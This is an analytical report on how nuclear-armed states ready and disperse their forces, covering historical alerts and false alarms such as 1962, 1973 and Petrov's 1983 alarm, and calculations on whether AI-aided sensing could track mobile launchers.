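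The roughly 1,800 warheads for Russia's shorter-range forces would take longest to prepare because they are in storage. Russia has also equipped Belarusian aircraft to deliver nuclear weapons, but the aircraft would probably have to collect them in Russia first. By March 2026, workers had nearly finished a rail line and loading platform inside a probable nuclear depot at Asipovichy in central Belarus. Storing warheads there would shorten the journey in a crisis, but there is no conclusive public evidence that Russia has sent any. NATO would find it very hard to ignore a train arriving at the depot during a crisis.

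### China's move towards silos and early warning

For decades China kept its warheads, missiles and launchers apart in peacetime, and it still stores most of its warheads separately. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages, from normal readiness to the order to fire. In the second stage, missile bases speed up their launch preparations and tighten security, and in the third they go to maximum readiness. In the fourth, designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives. In the fifth, a preparatory order sets exact times and sends mobile launchers to their launch sites. The sixth is the formal order to fire, which comes from the Central Military Commission, the body led by Xi Jinping that commands China's armed forces.

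At some point in this sequence, crews have to fit the warheads to the missiles. Each missile base has a unit that stores the warheads and can send them to the missile brigades by rail or road. For most brigades, the fitting probably happens at the base level, but at China's three new silo fields, the brigade's own staff probably do it on site. That could save time. If the warheads are already stored there, crews would also not need to transport them, which is the step satellites are most likely to detect.

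In April 2026, China's government told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that its nuclear forces are normally at a "moderate" level of alert. Under a nuclear threat, it said, the Central Military Commission would raise that level to prepare for a counterstrike and so deter the enemy from using nuclear weapons. China would presumably want its rival to notice at least some of these preparations. The rival would then have to decide whether China was trying to deter an attack or preparing for a first strike.

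China's three silo fields have 320 silos. According to Kristensen and Korda, the Pentagon's 2025 report on China's military says that China has loaded missiles into more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues found no widespread loading in images from several commercial satellite companies, but crews may have loaded missiles when no satellite was overhead. It is also unknown whether any of the missiles carry warheads.

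The Pentagon thinks China is building these silos for an "early warning counterstrike", which is a form of launch on warning. According to its report, Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then probably confirm the attack. If the incoming missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, China's leaders have about 26 minutes to confirm the attack, decide how to respond and launch their own missiles. A missile fired from a nearby submarine would leave them much less time.

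A warhead in a mountain depot cannot be launched on that timetable. To use an early-warning counterstrike, China would have to fit warheads to some missiles in peacetime or early in a crisis. The new posture could therefore reduce the need to send launchers into the hills but make fitting warheads more urgent. It would also make China more vulnerable to false alarms, which matter less to a state that plans to absorb an attack before responding.

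One exercise suggests that Chinese units have practised launching before an incoming missile hits them. In November 2021, umpires told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered the battalion to launch from where it was. Published accounts did not specify whether the unit had nuclear or conventional missiles.

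Kristensen and colleagues are not convinced that China has formally adopted launch on warning. They think the silos, satellites and drills could just as well be meant to let China disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis, though not necessarily on warning. China still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. The silo fields are also beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles, so China would have less reason to fear losing them in the conventional phase of a war.

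Xi has purged senior officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, so he seems unlikely to trust officers with many warheads in normal times. This could make a crisis more dangerous, because he may then have to hand the warheads over when a rival is watching most closely. But a larger arsenal could make China's leaders less worried about losing it and less likely to overreact, as Kristensen and colleagues suggest. That seems most likely to help in the early days of a crisis, and would probably help less once the missiles were armed and a warning had reached the command centre.

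### Assembling weapons in a crisis: Pakistan, India and North Korea

Pakistan has about 170 warheads and stores them apart from its launchers. Before it could use any of them, crews would have to take warheads out of storage, fit them and move the weapons away from known bases. How long this takes is not public. Some missiles would also have to travel a long way forward. By Kristensen and Korda's figures, 50 of Pakistan's 126 land-based launchers carry missiles with a range of 300 kilometres or less, including 24 whose missiles have a range of only 70 kilometres. Pakistan intends its shortest-range missiles to stop an Indian ground offensive, so it may want them near the front early in a war. There they would be closer to Indian sensors and guns and harder to keep under central control.

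Surveillance could expose nuclear forces at each of these steps, and a rival could then attack them with conventional weapons. In May 2025, Indian conventional strikes hit Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions. Pakistani commanders could reasonably conclude that warheads and launchers should leave such bases sooner next time. But Indian analysts who saw the launchers leave would not know whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, because many of Pakistan's missiles can carry either.

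India's position is easier in some ways. Because it has pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, its warheads only have to survive, and do not have to be ready at the start of a conventional war. India has also begun to put missiles in sealed canisters and send submarines on patrol, which Kristensen and Korda take as a sign that it may be starting to keep some warheads on their launchers in peacetime. That would shorten the preparations and let a prime minister wait longer before ordering them, but India would then have armed weapons in the field every day, with the risk of accident or unauthorised use.

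Kristensen and Korda think India may occasionally send a submarine to sea with about 12 warheads. But the submarine's K-15 missile has a range of about 700 kilometres, so it cannot reach China's main cities from the Indian Ocean. A missile with five times that range needs more tests. Until it is ready, India has to rely mainly on land-based missiles and aircraft against China.

North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads but well over 100 launchers for missiles that might carry them. An attacker would have difficulty knowing which launchers hold nuclear-armed missiles, and so would have a reason to target all of them. North Korea's newest long-range missiles use solid fuel, so crews do not have to fuel them before launch, a step that would take time and could reveal the launcher. There is no public evidence that North Korea has an operational warhead for its intercontinental missiles.

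Kim Jong Un may worry less about losing his launchers than about being killed before he can give an order. A North Korean law of September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of the country's nuclear forces. It is unclear how this would work in practice. Someone might have advance permission to launch, or the law might be largely a threat to deter attacks on the leadership. AI that helps an enemy locate leaders or break into command networks would increase Kim's fear. Dispersing launchers would do little to reduce it, so he might loosen control over the weapons instead.

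### Submarines at sea: Britain and France

Britain's nuclear force depends entirely on submarines. It has four, one of which is usually in overhaul. At least one is always at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. The government has said that this submarine is at several days' notice to fire. In a crisis, a prime minister could shorten the notice period without anyone outside seeing a change. Sending a second submarine to sea would be more visible.

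This arrangement puts little pressure on a prime minister as long as nobody can find the submarine. But Britain has no other nuclear force, so a breakthrough in submarine detection would affect it more than almost any other state. The routine is already under strain. Patrols that lasted 60 to 70 days in the 1970s have reportedly stretched to 150 to 200 days in recent years, because maintenance on the other submarines has run late. After such a patrol, a tired crew may be waiting for a replacement submarine that is not ready. Under the Northwood Declaration of July 2025, Britain and France agreed that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, potentially including submarine patrols, which might help cover such a gap.

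France also relies mainly on submarines, each with about 80 warheads, but it has around 50 Rafale aircraft that can carry nuclear cruise missiles. A president can use the aircraft to send a signal that other governments can see, while the submarines stay hidden, but the aircraft are easier to attack. France plans to base two more nuclear-capable squadrons at Luxeuil, in eastern France, by 2035, which would probably double the number of these aircraft.

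In March 2026, President Macron announced that France would increase its stockpile and stop publishing its size. The Wire China's *Why China’s Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* reports that he also offered to extend a French "nuclear umbrella" over Europe. If the umbrella includes nuclear-capable Rafales at allied airfields, France would have more places to disperse them. But Russia might read a flight meant to protect the aircraft as a deployment closer to its border. Basing them in allied countries before a crisis would make their presence less surprising, but would also make those bases known targets. Britain will face a similar problem in the early 2030s, when it plans to have 12 F-35As ready to carry American nuclear bombs for NATO.

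Israel does not officially acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so little is certain about its nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 90 warheads and assume that it stores them separately from its missiles and aircraft. Israel may also have nuclear cruise missiles for its submarines. Outsiders cannot say how long Israel would take to arm its missiles and aircraft, or whether a nuclear-armed submarine at sea already makes doing so less urgent.

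### How well the general rule holds

A common rule of thumb is that small, concentrated or unassembled forces come under pressure earliest. It works best for unassembled forces, because leaders must act sooner to allow time for preparation. Pakistan fits the rule well. China was an exception for decades, when it kept a small force with its warheads in storage and apparently accepted the risk. Kristensen and colleagues think an attack on China would probably follow a period of rising tension, which would leave time to fit the warheads. They also argue that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher in China's mountain tunnels.

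Force size is a less reliable guide to how much pressure a state faces to alert and disperse its weapons. North Korea has a small force and faces strong pressure, but Britain and France also have small forces and little need to rush because their submarines are already at sea. Concentration can be misleading too. Britain often has all of its immediately usable warheads on a single submarine, but it would face strong pressure if an enemy learned to track that submarine.

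Russia's long-range force does not fit the rule well. It is large and most of its warheads are already deployed, yet few states have more to disperse. Russia's shorter-range warheads, which are in storage, fit the rule better. The pressure can also fall on one part of a force while the rest is secure. Russia moved many of its bombers between bases in 2025, when Ukrainian drones were attacking its airfields, but its submarines and silo missiles remained ready to launch.

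A better test of the pressure on a leader is to ask how many warheads the leader thinks are enough for retaliation, how many would survive an attack today, and how long it would take to close the gap. Chinese leaders long seemed satisfied with a few surviving warheads. American and Russian planners have wanted hundreds, so they may feel pressure with a surviving force that China would consider large enough. But governments rarely publish the number they consider enough. China, for example, says it keeps its forces at the "minimum level" that national security requires, but it has never defined that level.

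### Why doctrine cannot predict a leader's decision

Official doctrine is partly a message to rivals, and leaders can benefit from keeping it vague. Kristensen and colleagues suggest that Putin may see some advantage in leaving others unsure when he would use nuclear weapons. China publicly promises not to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, but Chinese officials have privately said that it reserves the right to use them if a conventional attack hits its nuclear forces. Even insiders may not know which version would apply. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* cites the China specialist Tong Zhao, who has written that many top Chinese officials and experts know little about their government's nuclear strategy.

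The data on forces are more reliable, but they can also be badly wrong. In 1984, the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s. Estimates of Russian and American forces used to be much better because New START required the two countries to exchange data. Before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, the two countries had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications. Without such notifications, analysts in both countries have fewer records of ordinary activity to compare with what they see in a crisis.

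Even perfect data would show only what a force can do and how quickly, not when a leader would order an alert. Two Pakistani prime ministers with the same warheads, satellite pictures and advice might order one days apart. An observer who knows all six stages of a Chinese alert can roughly predict what the Rocket Force would do after each order, but not how frightened Xi would have to be to give the first one.

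## Historical cases: alerts, false alarms and what rivals noticed

Past crises make it easier to study how frightened a leader must be before ordering an alert, because governments have since opened some of their files, though most of the open files are American. In *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021), the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, found that the United States put its forces on alert almost routinely in the 1950s and early 1960s, usually with the stated aim of deterring an adversary or supporting diplomacy. The United States was usually the stronger side, so few of these alerts resemble the situation of a leader whose launchers are all in garrison. They are better evidence of how rivals read an alert than of what leaders do when they fear losing their weapons.

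### October 1962

The biggest alert began on October 22, 1962, the day President Kennedy revealed that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and announced a naval blockade. Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran America's bombers and land-based missiles. A planning paper from that day, now in the National Security Archive's collection, called for SAC to start dispersing its bombers at noon, several hours before Kennedy spoke. The planners expected the dispersal to draw no particular comment because SAC practised it regularly.

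Two days later SAC went to DEFCON 2, the highest alert level American forces have ever reached. According to SAC's own history of the crisis, described in Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons were ready to strike Soviet targets. At any moment 65 nuclear-armed bombers were in the air. Another 183 bombers, all B-47s, flew to more than 30 airfields, according to History in Pieces' *SAC B-47s Memphis Airport Cuban Missile Crisis*. Spreading the bombers out made them safer from Soviet missiles, but those at civilian airfields were easier for passers-by to see.

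Moscow could learn of the alert directly because SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, broadcast an alert message on open radio channels, as JFK+50's *Missile Crisis Day 9* (2015) recounts. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official during the crisis who later wrote its history, believed Power did this on his own initiative.

Even so, Soviet leaders seem to have been more impressed by the general American mobilisation around the Caribbean than by the bomber alert. This makes sense if they were trying to work out what the United States would do next. American bombers could have attacked the Soviet Union at any time that year, but the troops, ships and fighter aircraft gathering near Florida were new and pointed to an invasion of Cuba within days.

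*Nuclear Threats and Alerts* (Burr and Kimball, 2022) reports that the Soviet Union also raised its nuclear readiness, but not as far. Soviet forces needed more preparation. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that early Soviet missiles stood on duty without their warheads and that Soviet bombers never patrolled with nuclear weapons. If long preparation times create pressure to start early, Khrushchev should have been under great pressure to arm his forces. It is hard to tell whether he held back out of caution or because his forces could do little more in the time available.

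The alert lasted well beyond the most dangerous days. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles on October 28, but SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until November 21. The last of the dispersed B-47s returned home on November 24, according to *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris 2012). The two governments were still arguing about Soviet bombers in Cuba, and Washington was in no hurry to lower its readiness.

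### Two alerts in 1969

The public record does not show which units, if any, moved in the Soviet missile alert of March 1969, or whether Beijing noticed at the time. Later Soviet threats were more public. In September, Victor Louis, a Soviet writer with KGB connections, wrote in the London *Evening News* that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at Chinese nuclear facilities. Perkovich points out that Louis ended by reporting no noticeable preparations for war in Moscow, which hinted that the aim was to pressure China.

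By October, Chinese leaders feared that Moscow would use the coming border talks as cover for a surprise attack, and many of them left Beijing. According to Michael Gerson's study of the conflict, China also put its small nuclear force on full alert. American analysts noticed a Chinese alert that month, perhaps the same one, but wrote in a declassified assessment available from the National Security Archive that they did not know its purpose. Moscow's pressure got Beijing to negotiate, but it also gave China a reason to ready its nuclear weapons.

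The American analysts were looking at Chinese and Soviet forces that month to find out whether anyone had noticed President Nixon's secret alert. Sagan and Suri linked the alert to Vietnam, but State Department historians with access to the classified files could not confirm the link. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* (2011) reports that the historians found two possible explanations. Nixon may have wanted Moscow to press North Vietnam to negotiate, or he may have wanted to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, carried out the alert without being told its objectives, and complained afterwards that he therefore could not judge its success.

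A plan in the files of the National Security Archive (1969) called for measures that the Soviets would readily recognise as preparation for a confrontation, but that officials could plausibly explain to the public as something else. In his order to SAC, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), Wheeler called for actions that would be "discernible to the Soviets" without being threatening. SAC grounded its training flights from October 13 and put as many bombers as possible back on alert. The Navy shadowed Soviet merchant ships heading for Hanoi's ports. At the end, SAC flew nuclear-armed bombers over northern Alaska on 18-hour flights.

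A week into the alert, the defence secretary's staff were still asking whether the Soviets had detected it and whether the risks were manageable, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Intelligence analysts reviewed Soviet and Chinese military movements and attributed most of them to local events or to High Heels, an American exercise that Moscow already knew about. Only one type of activity, redacted in the released document, seemed clearly related to the alert. The final version of their assessment, also at the National Security Archive, found no general Soviet alert and no sign of acute concern.

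Better Soviet sensors would probably have picked up more of the grounded aircraft and unusual ship movements, but they could not have revealed the alert's purpose, which even the general running it did not know. Because Moscow and Washington were not in a crisis at the time, Soviet analysts had little reason to read the activity as preparation for war, which made the alert safer than it might have been but also useless as a signal.

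### October 1973

The alert of October 1973 came during a real confrontation. Egypt and Syria had attacked Israel on October 6, and by October 24 Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army despite a ceasefire. That evening the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Nixon that Moscow might send troops on its own to enforce the ceasefire. Burr and Kimball call this threat a bluff. Henry Kissinger and a few other officials responded by putting U.S. forces worldwide on DEFCON 3. Nixon took no part because, in Burr and Kimball's account, he was drunk.

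According to National Security Archive documents, 99.5 percent of American ICBMs, which are always close to ready, were on high alert during the crisis. The Pentagon also took more visible steps, recalling B-52 bombers from Guam, alerting an airborne division and moving aircraft carriers. Kissinger wanted Moscow to notice quickly but later wrote that he was surprised to find the alert on the morning news. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recorded in *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (Dobrynin, 1974) that radio stations were reporting the alert before the White House telephoned him.

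The Soviet leadership chose not to respond. Viktor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended the Politburo's meetings during the war, recalled that some members wanted to mobilise in response. Brezhnev preferred to let Nixon calm down. Soviet troops never went to Egypt, but this does not show that the alert deterred them, because Brezhnev may have been bluffing about sending them. Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, used newly opened Soviet documents to argue that the confrontation came from bad crisis management and not from a Soviet plan to undermine American influence.

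New sensing may have added to the American alarm. According to the news agency JTA, CIA briefings released decades later indicate that American intelligence had detected a Soviet ship believed to be taking nuclear weapons to Egypt. Historians have not established what the ship was carrying. A detector that picks up a possible warhead, but cannot confirm it or show who will control it, alarms officials when they most want certainty. A better detector would have raised the pressure to alert forces if there were warheads aboard and lowered it if the ship was carrying something else.

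By contrast, CNA (2013), an American research organisation, concluded that Israel's nuclear readiness steps early in the same war were precautionary and not meant as a signal. It thought American officials very likely saw reports of these steps and took little notice, because they already knew Israel might use nuclear weapons in desperation and did not think the situation was that desperate. Their existing beliefs were the main reason they read these protective measures correctly.

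### How orders changed on the way down

*Nuclear Alerts and Crisis Management* (Sagan, 1985) examines how well political leaders controlled the American DEFCON alerts of 1960, 1962 and 1973. In May 1960, after a summit in Paris collapsed, Defence Secretary Thomas Gates wanted to raise readiness quietly, concentrating on communications, but the Joint Chiefs ordered DEFCON 3. Bases recalled their personnel so publicly that the alert was in the news almost at once, which sent the Soviet Union a public signal that Gates had not ordered.

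The commands followed Gates's order. An alert level is a set of standing instructions, and each command carries out its own part. A leader who orders "DEFCON 3" may be thinking of telephone lines, while a base commander is thinking of recalling pilots from leave. This mismatch is a common source of unintended signals, even without new technology.

During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, civilian officials at the Pentagon worked around the clock to keep military operations from having unintended consequences, according to the National Security Archive (2012). Still, on October 27 an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. The American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow. Strategic Air Command's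 historians noted that American radar operators missed the shoot-down as it happened because they were using the relevant radars for the National Security Agency. Dobbs, who interviewed veterans on both sides, concluded that the main danger came from events that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev could fully control.

Sagan's later book, *The Limits of Safety* (1993), describes a false alarm on the night of October 25. A guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a person, fired at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and crews ran to nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them from taking off.

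Sagan and Suri found similar problems in the alert of October 1969, which they judged ineffective and dangerous. SAC's own review of the bomber flights over Alaska described some of the air traffic arrangements as unsafe. Nixon wanted to show Moscow and Hanoi that he was willing to take risks, but the alert risked a collision between aircraft carrying nuclear weapons, which would not have served that purpose.

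AI-enabled command networks could let a leader ask what actions an alert order will trigger at each base, and see whether a unit has interpreted the order differently. That would have helped Gates, but it would have helped less with the wiring at Volk Field, because nobody had thought to check whether a sabotage alarm in one state could launch fighters in another.

### American false alarms

The alerts described so far began with a person's decision, but in other cases the reason to act came from a machine. On October 28, 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Sagan's book traces the error to a test tape simulating such an attack, which was running just as a real satellite came over the horizon. The warning reached commanders too late for them to act before the predicted impact, and they learned it was false when nothing exploded.

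On November 9, 1979, a simulation again appeared on live screens, this time showing a large Soviet missile attack to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and to other command centres. Missile crews received a preliminary warning, and about ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, saw that no missiles were being detected, and called off the alarm within minutes.

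Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) connects this alarm with a story from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. The story fits better with another alarm, on June 3, 1980, because it takes place at three in the morning and the November alarm happened in mid-morning, Washington time. In Gates's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was woken and told that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A further call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a final call that other warning systems had detected nothing.

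That alarm came from a faulty computer chip that cost less than a dollar. The number of missiles on the screens kept changing, which made officers suspicious. SAC still ordered its bomber crews to start their engines, and the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off. Three days later the fault recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again.

These steps began a dispersal. Unlike mobile launchers, bombers waiting beside a runway can get away after missiles are in flight. Commanders can also call them back, so it was reasonable for SAC to act on weak evidence, as long as the Soviet Union did not notice the bombers leaving and respond.

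Soviet leaders knew about the false alarm of November 1979 because newspapers reported it. Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error had been extremely dangerous. American officials privately thought the letter was propaganda. It may have been, but the Soviet government also had good reason to complain about a false warning of a Soviet attack.

Better analysis would probably have lowered the pressure in both cases. Software that compared each alarm with the raw sensor data could have exposed the mistake in seconds. But speeding up other parts of the system might have made things worse. If the computers had sent the alarm straight to the bomber bases with an order to take off, SAC's bombers would have been safe a few minutes sooner, but officers would not have had time to find the error before they took off.

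The White House was also debating a more dangerous use of the same warning data, which was to launch missiles while the country was under attack. William Odom, the military aide who made the calls to Brzezinski, argued against this option in an autumn 1979 memorandum, since published by the National Security Archive. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to establish that American missiles were under attack, and that the launch would hit empty Soviet silos. Missiles cannot be recalled, so a false alarm that launched them would start a war, whereas one that sent up bombers would waste fuel and frighten the crews.

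### The Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983

The best-known false alarm happened on the night of September 26, 1983, at a command centre south of Moscow. A computer analysing data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. But the satellite's visual images did not confirm the launches, and he reported the alarm as false. An investigation reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

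Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks this exaggerates the danger because several steps remained before a launch. The alarm had probably already reached the General Staff automatically, and the General Staff received alarms fairly often. If it had believed this one, the duty officer would have set up a conference call with the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could have issued a "preliminary command", which connects the communication links needed for a launch. In peacetime, Soviet missile forces could not physically carry out a launch order without it. The leaders would then normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering retaliation.

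Soviet planners accepted this delay because they expected enough missiles to survive. They needed to hit only a fairly small number of targets, so they could still retaliate after losing much of the land-based force. They also had little choice, because their radars stood on Soviet territory and gave too little notice for a considered decision to launch on warning.

Matvei Burlakov, a Soviet general who had commanded forces in Germany, said in a 2005 interview quoted by Maloney (2015) that plans in the 1980s were to strike pre-emptively when tensions rose in a crisis. This suggests that Soviet restraint after a satellite alarm may not have extended to every part of the armed forces. But it is one officer's memory, and his command was in Europe, where plans for battlefield nuclear weapons differed from those for intercontinental missiles, so it does not overturn Podvig's account of how the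 strategic system worked.

Better software would have prevented the September alarm. Petrov doubted the alarm partly because the system was new and had a poor reputation, and partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. An officer with a more reliable system would have fewer alarms to judge, but also less reason to doubt each one.

Podvig describes an even clearer case of useful distrust. In the mid-1970s, a computer malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Only one division obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake. If the communication system had been more trustworthy, the malfunction might have put much of the Soviet missile force on alert, and American intelligence would have had to work out why.

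Better communication would have done more than better radar to prevent some errors. In January 1978, the commander of a radar station in the Far East ran a training program that simulated a Chinese missile attack. He wanted to entertain a visiting party official and had not notified headquarters. The alarm reached the General Staff, and officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase during the incident, but Podvig doubts that he did.

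### The Soviet computer model and Able Archer

From about 1979, the KGB used a computer model to track whether the Soviet Union was falling dangerously behind the United States. The most detailed public description is in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The model combined about 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors to score Soviet power relative to American power, which was set at 100. Soviet officials considered a score of 60 safe, 70 desirable and 40 dangerously low. By 1984 the score had reportedly dropped to 45.

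Moscow also used a separate intelligence programme, RYAN (from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack"), to look for signs that the West was about to strike. It told KGB officers abroad to watch for lights burning late in government offices and for unusual blood donation campaigns. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said his colleagues didn't believe such signs but reported them because Moscow had asked for them. Their reports then gave Moscow more reason to worry. This was an extreme version of the problem in Schelling's second model, where frightened people act on weaker evidence.

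Better data might not have calmed the KGB. If the Soviet economy really was falling behind, more accurate figures would have lowered the model's score further. The model measured relative power, and a stronger rival is not always planning to attack. Better analysis could have helped only if someone had challenged the assumption that weakness invites a surprise attack, which came from the officials who built the model. Many of them remembered the German invasion of 1941.

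In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual command exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The advisory board's report describes unusual Soviet steps at the time. Soviet air forces suspended most flights from November 4 to 10, probably to have more aircraft ready for combat. Some units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert, and helicopters reportedly moved nuclear warheads from storage to the units that would use them.

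Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the head of US Air Force intelligence in Europe, saw some of this activity and advised against raising American readiness in response. He did not know how far the Soviet preparations had gone. Later intelligence indicated that some squadrons had orders to load nuclear bombs and be ready in 30 minutes. One squadron reported an unexpected weight and balance problem with its aircraft, which analysts took to mean that the crews were loading real weapons in a combination they had never tried before.

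Better American sensing might therefore have made the episode more dangerous. With a complete picture of the airfields, Perroots would have seen bombs on aircraft and might have found it hard to recommend doing nothing. Better Soviet sensing, by contrast, would probably have lowered the pressure, if it had shown that NATO's real forces were not moving while headquarters exchanged practice messages.

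Historians disagree about how close this came to war. The advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might inadvertently have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. A study by the CIA historian Benjamin Fischer is more restrained. Business Insider's *A Declassified CIA Paper Shows How Close The US And The Soviets* describes his view that Soviet fears were real but the two sides were not necessarily about to fight a nuclear war. Fischer also cites a classified Soviet memorandum on the Korean airliner that Soviet fighters had shot down that September. The memorandum largely matched Moscow's public claim that the airliner had been spying, which is evidence that at least some of the fear was not propaganda.

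Simon Miles doubts that there was a war scare. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) uses records from Soviet allies to argue that Warsaw Pact commanders knew Able Archer was an exercise and that RYAN was still at an early stage in 1983. The CIA had similarly judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The reports of loaded aircraft are the strongest evidence for alarm, while the strongest evidence against it is that nobody has found a Politburo discussion of an impending attack. These could both be accurate, because an air force can load bombs as a precaution during a rival's exercise while its political leaders are busy with something else.

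### The limits of the record

Little of this evidence comes from Soviet files. Podvig says there are almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents, so historians rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Even an alert that Soviet leaders had reason to publicize can be hard to trace. The first known mention in Moscow's media of a Soviet alert during the 1973 war came in February 1974, when an Arabic radio broadcast quoted an Egyptian editor, according to FBIS's *Moscow Reference to Soviet "Alert" in Mideast War* (1974). The American record also has gaps, and Quandt (2023) finds that historians still understand the 1973 crisis much less well than the 1962 one.

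Bennett's *Historical Case Study* identifies twelve episodes in which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons. It includes any heightened nuclear alert that a top leader ordered in a crisis, even one meant only to protect forces. This broad definition helps avoid missing cases, but the resulting count cannot show whether protective alerts tend to lead towards nuclear use, because it already treats them as instances of contemplating use. Bennett adds that secrecy makes the record of known close calls incomplete and biased, and that the true number is presumably higher.

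None of the cases ended in nuclear war, but this tells us less about the risk than it seems to. If each of Bennett's twelve episodes had carried a 1 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been about 89 percent. At 5 percent each, it would have been about 54 percent. Peace was the likely outcome in either case, so we cannot tell from it which figure is closer. The record is also subject to survival bias, because historians can study only a world in which people survived. The officers who doubted their screens in 1979 and 1983 were right, but all the alarms in the record were false, so it includes no cases of officers doubting a warning of a real attack.

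## Calculations: whether dispersed forces can still hide

During the Cold War, few people thought anyone could follow a mobile launcher for long. Analysts have since tried to calculate whether better sensors change that. Their results bear on the chance that an attack on dispersed launchers would still disarm the state, which was the most important number in the earlier model of when dispersal is worthwhile.

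### The time between sightings

Suppose a satellite photographs a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour and then passes out of view. Five minutes later, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of about 35 square kilometres. After thirty minutes, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the time, so a gap six times as long leaves 36 times as much ground to search.

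Roads and terrain limit where to search in both areas, because a vehicle weighing more than 50 tonnes cannot drive just anywhere. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) used an average of 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of China. At that density, the larger area contains about 210 kilometres of road and the smaller one about six. But the launcher may have pulled off the road and stopped under cover, so a searcher can't look only for moving vehicles.

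The launcher can also keep driving after the last picture, while the attacker identifies it, decides to fire and waits for the weapon to arrive. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. Hypersonic gliders would cut this by only three to six minutes. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive new information after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the link. Even if satellites never lost sight of the launcher, it would therefore have at least 20 minutes to drive and could end up anywhere within about 560 square kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that an attacker would need either a very large number of warheads or a new kind of long-range missile to make use of perfect tracking.

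An attacker who wants to prevent retaliation also has to find nearly every launcher. Suppose a tracking system has a 95 percent chance of knowing where any one launcher is, and that its failures are independent. It would have only a 36 percent chance of locating all 20 launchers in a force at the same moment. Against Russia's 198 mobile intercontinental missiles, even 99 percent reliability would give only a 14 percent chance of locating them all. In practice the failures would not be independent, because a software flaw could hide many launchers at once and a spy in the right headquarters could expose them all.

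### What AI adds

AI could help a searcher sort images, predict where a launcher is going and combine data from different sensors. Sorting images is difficult because trucks far outnumber launchers. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that software that mistakes one in 10,000 ordinary vehicles for a launcher could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. The estimate implies roughly a million other vehicles per launcher. Software with a tenth of that error rate would still produce about ten false targets per launcher, though analysts could check ten much more easily than 100.

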